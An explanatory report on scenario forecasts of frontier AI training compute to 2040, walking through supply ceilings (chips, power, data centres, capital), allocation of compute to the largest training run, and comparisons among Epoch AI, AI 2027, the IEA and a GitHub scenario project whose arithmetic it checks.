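# Supply and Allocation Scenarios for Frontier AI Compute to 2040, and How to Read the Range of Outcomes

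## What the forecasts count and why two sets of assumptions are needed

Training compute is the amount of computation used to produce an AI model. It has grown rapidly for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the growth for the largest language models at about 10,000-fold since 2020. More compute has consistently meant better performance, so estimating how large training runs could be in 2030 or 2040 helps in judging how capable AI might be then.

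The forecasts depend on how much AI computing capacity the world builds and how much of it goes into a single training run. Scenario studies make several assumptions about each and combine them, which produces a range of outcomes instead of one number.

### The units

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A floating-point number is stored in a form of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent, and adding or multiplying two of them is one FLOP. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is slightly wider and includes "any mathematical operation or assignment" with such numbers. Training takes so many operations that the totals are written in powers of ten. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. It was the largest known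 training run when Epoch AI compiled the figure. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about three.

FLOP measures a number of operations, so chip speed is given in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts express capacity in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times as high, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These peaks are specifications, and real performance can fall well short of them.

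An H100-equivalent figure describes the stock of chips on some date, whereas a training run uses a flow, the FLOP those chips deliver over weeks or months. The yearly flow is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the seconds in a year, and utilisation, which is the fraction of peak output left after idle time and inefficiency. For all the world's AI chips, this is the year's usable compute.

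*AI Economy Timelines*, a small GitHub project from May 2026, does this calculation for every year to 2040. The project credits its memos to an automated pipeline, and its figures are not authoritative forecasts, but its arithmetic can be checked, so it is a good worked example. The base case in its memo *Supply Capacity Model* (2026) has 3.18 million H100-equivalents in 2024. The memo counts 16-bit operations, of which an H100 can do about 990 trillion per second. The whole stock running at full speed for a year (31.5 million seconds) would deliver about 9.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The memo's usable figure is 3.97 × 10²⁸, which implies utilisation of 40%.

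Two FLOP totals are comparable only if both use the same number format, because the same chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Some of the chips sold may also not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

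### Three quantities that share a name

"AI compute" can mean the usable compute of the whole world, one company, or one training run, and these amounts differ greatly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all rented from cloud companies. That was 10% to 15% of the world's operating stock. Roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to inference, meaning the running of finished models for users, and the other half to research and development.

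Only part of the research half goes into the run that produces a finished model, because developers also spend heavily on experiments beforehand. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* supports this with evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If OpenAI's pattern is similar, as Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024 suggests, its largest run took at most roughly 3% or 4% of the world's compute. It would therefore be misleading to read a figure for global capacity as the size of a model.

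People can make the same error with growth rates. According to the project's *Executive Summary*, its readers' most common mistake is to treat the growth of single runs and the growth of all global compute as comparable trends.

### Forecast, projection, scenario

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 story of rapid AI progress, predicts that the world's stock of AI chips will reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, ten times the level of March 2025. Counting the chips at that date would show whether the prediction was right.

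A projection is what follows from a trend or a model if nothing disturbs it. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that training compute was growing 4× to 5× a year and recommended that rate as a baseline for future growth, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. If the trend breaks, that does not necessarily make the projection wrong.

A scenario describes what would follow if its stated assumptions held. To estimate how many models would pass given compute thresholds by 2030, Epoch AI built a "conservative" and an "aggressive" scenario from three inputs: investment in the largest training run, the number of models each year, and the number of models close in size to the largest run. Nobody has to believe that either will come true. An outcome that differs from a scenario may only mean that its assumptions did not hold, so a criticism of the scenario has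 to address its assumptions or its arithmetic.

People use the three words loosely, and more than one can apply to the same piece of work. *AI Economy Timelines* is a set of scenarios, each of which yields a projection to 2040. It also fits a trend line to past training runs, which the memo *Allocation Layer* (2026) describes as "not a forecast".

### The identity

Everything in a study of this kind rests on one equation:

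**largest training run = usable compute × allocation multiplier**

The largest training run is the FLOP that goes into the biggest single model of a given year. The allocation multiplier is the fraction of that year's usable compute which the run takes. In the base case of *Allocation Layer*, the multiplier for 2024 is 3.51%, and 3.51% of 3.97 × 10²⁸ is 1.39 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For 2040 the multiplier is 0.42% and usable compute is 1.65 × 10³¹, which gives 6.9 × 10²⁸. Total compute grows about 400-fold over those sixteen years while the largest run grows only 50-fold, because its share shrinks by a factor of eight. (The starting point looks high. It is nearly three times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which came out a year later.)

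The equation is true by definition, because the multiplier is the ratio of the other two quantities, so it can't be used for forecasting without estimates of future values. It is useful because it splits one question into two that need different evidence. Usable compute depends on chip production, electricity, buildings and money. The multiplier depends on how many companies compete for the chips, how each divides its compute between serving customers, running experiments and training, and how long a training run lasts. For example, a run that uses a tenth of the world's chips for three months uses 2.5% of the year's compute.

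Other studies follow the same two steps. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, assumed a stock of 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for training, accounted for the split among several companies and the chips used to serve models, and estimated that the largest training run would use between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. AI 2027 also models global compute production first, then its distribution among companies.

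### Why one trend line is not enough

A simpler method would be to extrapolate from past training runs. According to Epoch AI's dashboard as of November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Epoch AI has given a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× for that rate. The dashboard also shows that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, though Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

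The 2.5× rate applies to each quarter's additions. The stock can grow at a different pace, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will slow towards the same rate.

By the identity, a run can grow faster than usable compute only if its multiplier rises. Suppose that runs grow 5× a year, that the chip stock grows 3× with usable compute in step, and that the largest run starts at 1% of the total. Its share then grows by a factor of 5/3 every year. With the first run set at 1 unit, the sum goes like this:

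| Years from start | Largest run | World's usable compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 125 | 2,700 | 5% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 72,900 | 21% |
| 9 | 1,953,125 | 1,968,300 | 99% |

After about nine years, one training run would need all the AI compute in the world, leaving none for other companies or users. The date depends heavily on the inputs. If the stock grows 2.5× a year, a run's share of the stock doubles annually and reaches 100% in under seven years. If runs grow only 4× a year and the stock still triples, it takes sixteen years. A different starting share would change the date, but runs would still reach the limit as long as they grow faster than the stock.

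The trend would have to slow well before that. Epoch AI does a similar calculation for companies instead of training runs. If the top two developers hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their growth is limited by growth in the total. Epoch AI estimates that continuing to grow 4× a year would then require yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

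The multiplier also rose in the past partly because developers made their training runs longer, by about 1.4× a year since 2020. A longer run uses a larger share of the year's compute without any extra chips. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs will reach this limit around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once. Based on spending up to mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* judged that companies could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one to two years, even if their chip stocks grew more slowly, by giving training a larger fraction of their chips.

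The trend in total compute also does not determine the size of the largest training run on its own. Epoch AI points out that a company with one million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time, or put most of those chips into one far larger run. With the same stock of chips, the largest run would be more than ten times as large in the second case.

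### What a grid of combinations is

A supply scenario is a set of assumptions that fixes usable compute in each year, and an allocation scenario is a set that fixes the multiplier. One of each makes a combination, and the full set of combinations is a grid. Here is a small invented one, for a single future year:

| | Multiplier 0.5% | Multiplier 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Usable compute 1 × 10³⁰ FLOP** | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
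| **Usable compute 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP** | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 6 × 10²⁸ |

The spread, which is the highest outcome divided by the lowest, is 12 here because supply varies by a factor of three and the multiplier by a factor of four. *AI Economy Timelines* has a four-by-four grid of scenarios for every year from 2024 to 2040. The four supply scenarios are a base case, plentiful money, scarce chips and scarce data-centre capacity. The four allocation scenarios are a base case and three in which inference, a race to train the largest model, or AI research takes more of the compute.

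Such a grid shows how far apart the outcomes lie under the stated assumptions, and which set of assumptions moves the result more (in the invented grid, allocation does, by 4 to 3). Readers can also work backwards from a forecast. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP fits only in the bottom right-hand cell, so anyone who expects one in that year must assume both generous supply and a high multiplier, and can be asked to defend each. The grid doesn't assign probabilities to the cells, but as the year approaches, figures for chip sales can rule out a row and figures on how companies use their chips can rule out a column.

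## How a supply scenario is built

A supply scenario gives the world's usable compute for each year. Chips need electricity and a building to house them, and all of these cost money, so a shortage of one input limits how much of the others can be used. *AI Economy Timelines* calculates how many H100-equivalents each input could support on its own in a given year and takes the lowest number. The input with the lowest number is the binding constraint. The other inputs are slack, meaning the world has more of them than it can use that year.

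### From shipments to usable compute

The project calculates four ceilings, all in H100-equivalents:

- chip ceiling = last year's stock + this year's shipments − retirements
- power ceiling = AI data-centre power × share of it that goes to AI work ÷ power per chip
- data-centre ceiling = AI data-centre power × packing efficiency ÷ power per chip
- money ceiling = cumulative capex ÷ cost of one installed chip

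Chip retirements matter more as the stock grows. In the base case a chip lasts five years, so keeping the stock constant requires replacing about a fifth of it every year. The base case reaches 959 million H100-equivalents in 2040, when replacement alone would take about 190 million a year, more than the scenario's entire 2030 stock of 118 million. A six-year lifetime would cut the shipments needed to hold the stock steady by about 17%, according to *Supply Capacity Model*.

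Power per chip is the chip's own draw, multiplied by 1.5 for the rest of the server and then by the data centre's overhead for cooling and power distribution. Packing efficiency is the fraction of a site's nominal power that is usable for frontier chips, given limits on cooling, floor space, transformers and permits. The cost of an installed chip is its price times a multiplier that covers servers, networking, the building and its power supply.

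*Project Scope*, the project's specification, then gives the total:

**usable compute = lowest ceiling × peak speed × seconds in a year × utilisation**

Anyone can reproduce the 2024 base case from the values in *Input Provenance*, the project's list of inputs and their sources. With a data-centre overhead of 1.2, the middle of the listed range, the power per chip is 0.7 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.26 kilowatts.

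| Ceiling | 2024 inputs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $210 billion ÷ ($30,000 × 2.2) | 3.18 million |
| Power | 12 million kW × 0.85 ÷ 1.26 kW | 8.1 million |
| Data centres | 12 million kW × 1.0 ÷ 1.26 kW | 9.5 million |

The project lists capex as the binding constraint for 2024, so the chip ceiling must also be above 3.18 million. Running that stock at peak speed for a year, minus the 60% lost to idle time and inefficiency, gives the project's published figure of 3.97 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

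The projection's starting point depends on a price and a budget. The list price of an H100 was somewhere between $25,000 and $40,000. Depending on the price alone, the 2024 stock is between 2.4 million and 3.8 million. The money ceiling also starts from zero in 2024, so it excludes chips bought earlier. AI 2027 estimated that the world already had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so the base case probably starts too low.

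The inputs are less certain for later years. The project grades about a quarter of its values as high confidence and about a fifth as low, and most of the low ones are for 2040. It sets values only for 2024, 2025, 2026, 2030 and 2040 and draws straight lines between them. The published figures for the middle years don't quite fit together. A 2030 stock of 118 million and a total of 1.35 × 10³⁰ FLOP imply 37% utilisation, but the project assumes that utilisation rises from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2040. The figures for 2024 and 2040 are consistent.

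### The four scenarios

All four scenarios go through the same formulas with different inputs.

| Scenario | Usable compute in 2030 (FLOP) | Usable compute in 2040 (FLOP) | Average growth a year | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.35 × 10³⁰ | 1.65 × 10³¹ | 46% | Capex to 2036, then chips |
| Capex-rich | 2.46 × 10³⁰ | 2.89 × 10³¹ | 50% | Chips to 2027, capex 2028–2034, then chips |
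| Chip-constrained | 7.05 × 10²⁹ | 6.54 × 10³⁰ | 38% | Capex to 2026, then chips |
| Power- or data-centre-constrained | 1.04 × 10³⁰ | 6.64 × 10³⁰ | 39% | Capex to 2026, then data centres |

Growth slows sharply over the period, which the average rates don't show. In the base case, usable compute grows 2.6-fold from 2024 to 2025 and doubles the year after, but grows only about 1.3-fold a year from 2030 onwards. Yearly capex rises from $210 billion to $1.5 trillion by 2030, then only doubles over the following decade.

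In the capex-rich scenario, technology companies, governments and AI labs spend far more, and the 2040 total is 1.75 times the base case. Money is still the limiting factor for seven years in the middle of the period, because cumulative spending falls behind the value of the growing chip stock.

The chip-constrained scenario has plenty of demand and money but slow growth in shipments. Its total compute in 2040 is 40% of the base case by the memo's own figures, though the memo's text says about 25%. Its chip stock is 36% of the base case. The stock is a smaller share than the compute because utilisation, calculated by dividing compute by stock, rises to 60%, against 55% in the other scenarios. This might happen if owners used scarce chips more intensively. The memo attributes the scenario to a low estimate by Epoch AI of 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030. But performing 7.05 × 10²⁹ FLOP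 in a year would take nearly 23 million at full utilisation, and about 45 million at 50%.

In the power- or data-centre-constrained scenario, chips and money are available but sites and grid connections are not. Packing efficiency falls from 1.0 to 0.65 by 2040, and data centres bind from 2027. According to the memo, power never binds in any scenario. That is less informative than it sounds, because the power and data-centre ceilings start from the same megawatts and differ only in the fraction applied to them. The fraction for power is the AI share, which is 0.80 here, and the fraction for data centres is packing efficiency. Data centres therefore become the lower ceiling as soon as packing efficiency drops below 0.80.

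The memo also attributes the absence of a power limit to a 24-fold gain in efficiency by 2030, a figure from Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying a fourfold gain in chip efficiency, a twofold gain from switching to 8-bit arithmetic and a threefold increase in the length of training runs. A longer run doesn't reduce the power a chip draws. In the memo's model, power per H100-equivalent falls by much less, from 0.7 to 0.25 kilowatts, or 2.8-fold. That is within the expected fourfold improvement in chips, so the input is reasonable even though the explanation for it is wrong.

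In 2040 the highest supply total is 4.4 times the lowest, up from 1.25 times in 2024. *Model Walkthrough*, a guide to the project's outputs, describes the gap as "roughly one order of magnitude", which overstates it. The two constrained scenarios are almost the same by 2040, so the grid then effectively has three supply levels.

An earlier version of *Supply Capacity Model*, with the same date, used round placeholder numbers as inputs, and replacing them accounts for almost all of the difference in results. The earlier base case reached 1.01 × 10³¹ in 2040, and the chip-constrained case reached 2.16 × 10³⁰, a third of the later figure. In 2030, the binding constraint was chips in the base case, where it is now capex, and power in the power-constrained case.

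### What taking the minimum does

Suppose in some year the chip ceiling is 100 million, the money ceiling 80 million and the power ceiling 150 million. The stock is then 80 million, the lowest of the three. Doubling the power ceiling leaves the stock unchanged. Doubling the money ceiling raises the stock by only 25%, to 100 million, where chips become the limit. Halving the money ceiling halves the stock, and even halving the power ceiling lowers it to 75 million.

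A shortfall in one input lowers total supply, and a surplus in another doesn't make up for it. A base case built from the middle estimate of every input will therefore tend to be too high.

The project tested its base case by scaling one input at a time for all years. The effects on usable compute in 2040, relative to the base case, were roughly these:

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | 0.55× | 1.5× |
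| Capex | 0.55× | 1.4× |
| AI data-centre power | 0.85× | 1.0× |

Taking the minimum of the ceilings should produce this pattern, but the numbers can't all be right. Chips are the binding constraint in 2040, so doubling capex alone should have no effect that year, but the total rises 40% in the test. The gain from doubling shipments implies that the money ceiling is at least 50% above the chip ceiling, so halving capex should leave at least 75% of the total, but it leaves 55% in the test. The tests are good enough to show that shipments and capex matter much more than power under these assumptions, but not to support finer conclusions.

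The scenarios also depend on what share of the big technology companies' capex counts as AI spending, which the project assumes is 75%. If the true share is 60%, base-case growth falls by about 3 percentage points a year, which compounds to a 2040 total about 28% lower.

Testing one input at a time also misses how inputs move together. *Output Guide*, the project's description of its files, gives the example of a chip shortage, which usually raises chip prices. In the model, higher prices would also lower the money ceiling, so a shortage could reduce compute by more than the shipments test suggests.

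A strict minimum leaves no room for buying more of a scarce input, but in practice money can do that, given time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, a Korean maker of the memory used in AI chips. Such spending would raise the chip ceiling a few years later. The model leaves this out, so its chip-constrained scenario is more rigid than the real supply chain, at least in the 2030s.

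### Other ways to estimate supply

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the 2024 study by Epoch AI, also calculated separate limits, but for the largest single training run in 2030. For the power limit, it projected that US data centres would have about 90 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, with 60 going to other uses. If one company held a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80% of that for one run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. Allowing for uncertainty, the range was 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

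The study looked at the two main constraints on chip production at the time, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into one unit, mostly with a process called CoWoS at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. HBM is the fast memory that feeds the processors. Epoch AI expected both to expand enough for chip output to grow 30% to 100% a year. From that growth, it estimated that 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents would be available for training, with a median of 100 million. It judged that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030 and that power was likely to be the first constraint.

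*AI Economy Timelines* uses this range and treats its median of 100 million chips as a guide to the world's entire stock, although Epoch AI was counting only chips available for training. Epoch AI put the entire stock's output at 2 × 10³⁰ to 4 × 10³¹ FLOP a year. The base case for 2030 is below the low end of that estimate, though a different number format could account for a factor of two of the gap.

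AI 2027's forecast, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, starts from chip production. It multiplies a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly gain in the quantity of chips, which gives growth of about 2.25-fold a year through 2027. Packaging and HBM limit the quantity, and the forecast projects that both will double each year, less an allowance for harder manufacturing. It then calculates the power and money required, which come to 62 gigawatts and about $1 trillion of data-centre spending in 2027. It therefore assumes that chips are the binding constraint, whereas the minimum model calculates which constraint binds. After 2027, the forecast projects that limits on wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, will slow growth in chip quantity to about 1.25-fold a year.

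The AI Futures Project has since lowered its longer-range numbers. Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts the group's 2025 estimate for global AI compute at 435 gigawatts by 2030, and a draft of the same forecast gives the newer figure as 300. Europe 2031 extends that curve from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. It then checks the result against the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the most advanced chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. About 700 of them should exist by 2031. Half of their capacity could supply 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the estimate requires.

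Growth in gigawatts understates growth in FLOP, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). If the whole stock of chips improved at that pace, a twelvefold rise in power over five years would increase compute about 65-fold.

In *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, forecasts data centres' electricity use, starting from industry projections of server shipments. In its base case, data centres use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 for AI and everything else, up from 415 in 2024. Three other cases vary the uptake of AI, the efficiency of hardware and software, and bottlenecks in the energy sector. Use in 2035 is about 700 terawatt-hours if AI spreads slowly and supply chains stay tight, 970 if efficiency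 improves quickly, and over 1,700 if uptake is strong and building is easy. These are partly scenarios of demand, which the project's supply model leaves out by assuming that all the compute it can supply is used.

The IEA's 2030 figure has hardly changed since. The agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, puts it at 950 terawatt-hours, and the *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 puts it at 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter piece by a reviewer of the agency's 2025 report, the one significant revision in the April update was to scale back the strong-growth case in the near term because of physical limits on building.

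| Forecast | Method | Horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Limits on power and chips, then one run's share | 2030 | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training |
| AI 2027 | Chip efficiency × chip quantity | 2027 | One path, to 100 million H100-equivalents |
| Europe 2031 | AI Futures Project's update, extended and checked against EUV capacity | 2031 | One path, to about 370 GW |
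| IEA, 2025 | Server shipments, AI uptake, efficiency | 2035 | 700 to over 1,700 TWh, all data centres |
| *Supply Capacity Model* | Lowest of four ceilings | 2040 | 6.5 × 10³⁰ to 2.9 × 10³¹ FLOP a year |

The different units hide a real disagreement. AI data centres with a capacity of 300 gigawatts would use about 2,600 terawatt-hours a year at full load and 1,300 at half load. Even the lower figure is above the IEA's 2030 total for all data centres worldwide, so the AI Futures Project and the IEA can't both be right about 2030 unless much of the AI capacity is idle. The project's base case, with 80 gigawatts for AI in 2030, is closer to the IEA's forecast because its power inputs come partly from the agency. If the chip-based forecasts are right, all four of its supply scenarios are too low for that year.

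### Do longer lead times slow growth?

A lead time is the interval between planning a project and putting the result to use. Epoch AI's essay on the subject argues that lead times lengthen as companies buy more compute, because each scale of spending runs into a slower kind of construction:

| Compute investment by one lab | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 years |
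| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

That is roughly one more year of lead time for every tenfold increase. The argument also assumes that investors are unsure of the returns. They therefore expand in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next, instead of committing to a thousandfold expansion at once. Longer lead times delay those results and so delay further investment. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI wrote, and that stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that lengthening lead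 times would push this to around 2035.

Epoch AI also gives the main counterarguments. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Developers can seek permits before funding is in place and build large sites in phases. Investors may find ways to judge returns before a system is in use. Automation might also shorten construction, though Epoch AI considers this very speculative. It concludes that lead times won't shrink enough to prevent a slowdown, but that the slowdown could be smaller than its best guess.

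Much of the five-year delay comes from the assumption that investors wait to see returns before spending more, but spending so far gives little support for this. The IEA puts the capital expenditure of the largest technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise a further 75% in 2026. The companies must have set their 2026 budgets before seeing most of the returns on their 2025 spending. Construction time is a stronger reason to expect a delay. If a new factory takes four or five years to build, a decision to build one in 2028 will hardly affect chip supply before 2032, however confident investors are.

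*AI Economy Timelines* does not include lead times. *Project Scope* lists a construction lag among the desired variables, but the inputs in *Input Provenance* do not include one. Delays can be represented only by lower figures for shipments or power, so a user who finds Epoch AI's argument convincing would need to reduce those figures, particularly in the capex-rich scenario.

### Which input was scarce in 2025 and 2026

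Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that power would be the first constraint. Over the next two years, the shortages were mostly in the chip supply chain, and they moved from one component to another.

Advanced packaging was the first bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to Epoch AI's data on chip components. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to 80–85%. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) cites a projection that the shortfall in CoWoS supply would narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

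Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. US export controls had largely closed the Chinese market, but the four designers' demand grew so quickly that they took nearly all HBM in the second half of the year. Micron, one of the three suppliers, has suggested that it can meet only half to two-thirds of expected demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and the IEA expects it to last at least that long.

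The supply of the most advanced processor wafers was less of a problem in 2025. Epoch AI compared the three components and found that the four designers used only about 12% of these wafers, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. They have less room to do so as AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) already described a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers, along with rising rental prices for chips almost two generations old.

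The evidence on power is more mixed. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data-centre capacity far exceeds what the grids can support, according to the IEA's November outlook. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines as bottlenecks alongside memory and packaging. But 93 purpose-built AI sites increased their capacity tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts, according to the November outlook. News outlets reported that half of the US data-centre capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation, but SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that tracks individual sites, rejected the claim. Power has delayed projects in some places, but there is little sign so far that it has determined the global total.

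A binding constraint sets the pace of growth, but supply still grew quickly under these limits. For example, the compute in Broadcom's shipments of Google's in-house chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The base case conflicts with the record in one respect, because it makes capex the binding constraint in 2025 and 2026, when buyers with money were competing for too few chips. The capex-rich scenario has the order right, with chips binding until 2027 and money afterwards. Money could plausibly become the limit later in the decade, since data-centre investment has outgrown what technology companies can pay for from their own balance sheets. The IEA expects the pace of building to depend increasingly on capital markets, and so on whether investors believe AI will earn a return.

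## How an allocation scenario is built

A supply scenario gives the world's total usable compute for each year. That total covers everything AI chips do, from answering chatbot users to choosing the videos in a social media feed. An allocation scenario sets how much of it goes to the largest training run. *Allocation Layer* first divides usable compute among six uses, then determines how much of the training share goes to the largest run.

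### From six uses to one run

The six uses are:

- inference
- training, the large runs that produce new models
- research experiments, the smaller runs that test ideas before a developer commits to a large one
- post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product
- safety work and evaluation
- compute that is reserved, idle or too scattered to use

The shares add up to 100% in every year, so a larger share for one use means a smaller share for others. The last category involves a little double counting, because the supply model has already subtracted idle time and inefficiency, but at 2% of the total it hardly matters.

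Three factors then reduce the training share to a single run:

- frontier labs' share, the fraction of the world's training compute that belongs to the leading developers
- concentration, the fraction of those labs' training compute that goes into the largest run
- contiguity, the fraction of that compute a single run can use, given that its chips must sit in connected clusters

**allocation multiplier = training share × frontier labs' share × concentration × contiguity**

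In the base case for 2024, the world has 3.97 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training gets 30% of that, or 1.19 × 10²⁸, and frontier labs account for 65% of training, or 7.7 × 10²⁷. The largest run gets 20% of the frontier labs' training compute, or 1.55 × 10²⁷, which falls to 1.39 × 10²⁷ after a 10% discount for contiguity. This is 3.51% of the world total.

Concentration is easier to picture as a number of runs. At 20%, the frontier labs have enough training compute for five runs of the largest size, and at 5% they have enough for twenty. The memo raises the possibility of using the number of runs as the input instead.

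### The four scenarios

| | Base, 2024 | Base, 2040 | Inference-heavy, 2040 | Training race, 2040 | Research acceleration, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 55% | 65% | 78% | 45% | 55% |
| Training | 30% | 18% | 10% | 35% | 18% |
| Research experiments | 8% | 10% | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| Post-training | 4% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Safety and evaluation | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Reserved or idle | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
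| Frontier labs' share | 65% | 55% | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| Concentration | 20% | 5% | 3% | 15% | 7% |
| Contiguity | 90% | 85% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| **Allocation multiplier** | **3.51%** | **0.42%** | **0.12%** | **3.2%** | **0.55%** |

The highest multiplier for 2040 is 27 times the lowest, and most of the variation comes from concentration. In the base case, the multiplier falls by a factor of 8.3 between 2024 and 2040. Concentration accounts for a factor of four, and the other three inputs together account for about two. In the training race, the 2040 multiplier is 7.7 times the base-case value, with a factor of three from concentration and nearly two from the training share. Contiguity matters least because it only varies between 80% and 95%.

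The research-acceleration scenario doubles the share for experiments to 20%, but the extra ten points come from inference and training stays at 18%, so the additional research doesn't affect the largest run. The multiplier is about a third higher than in the base case only because the scenario also raises concentration from 5% to 7%. If the ten points came from training instead, the multiplier would be 0.25%, less than half the published value.

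The memo prints a full set of 2024 shares only for the base case. Dividing its figures for the largest run by usable compute gives the multipliers for the other scenarios and for 2030:

| Scenario | 2024 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.42% |
| Inference-heavy | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.12% |
| Training race | 4.0% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Research acceleration | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.55% |

The inference-heavy and training-race scenarios already differ from the base case in 2024, and in the training race the largest run's share rises until 2030 and then falls. The 2030 column uses the memo's base-case total of 1.84 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is higher than the 1.35 × 10³⁰ in *Supply Capacity Model*. The higher number is probably right, because the base case's 118 million H100-equivalents would deliver that much at 50% utilisation.

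None of these shares has an outside source. The memo labels them all "scope_defaults", meaning default values from the project's own specification, and gives them medium confidence, which seems too high. According to the memo, concentration is the unsourced input that affects the result most, followed by the labs' share. The labs' share also depends on whether "frontier labs" means three companies, ten or thirty, which the model doesn't specify. Nobody has fitted the 2024 values to the record of past training runs. Early notes on *Allocation Layer* add that using one labs' share per scenario hides differences between labs, since some mostly serve customers and others mostly do research.

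### How developers divide their compute

Developers rarely disclose how they use their chips, so the evidence comes from a few companies. In March 2026, Epoch AI compared what three of them spent on compute for research and development with what their released models cost to train. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents, and Epoch AI took OpenAI's from its own earlier estimate. It then worked out the cost of each final run, meaning the run that produces the released model, from the run's FLOP:

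**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour**

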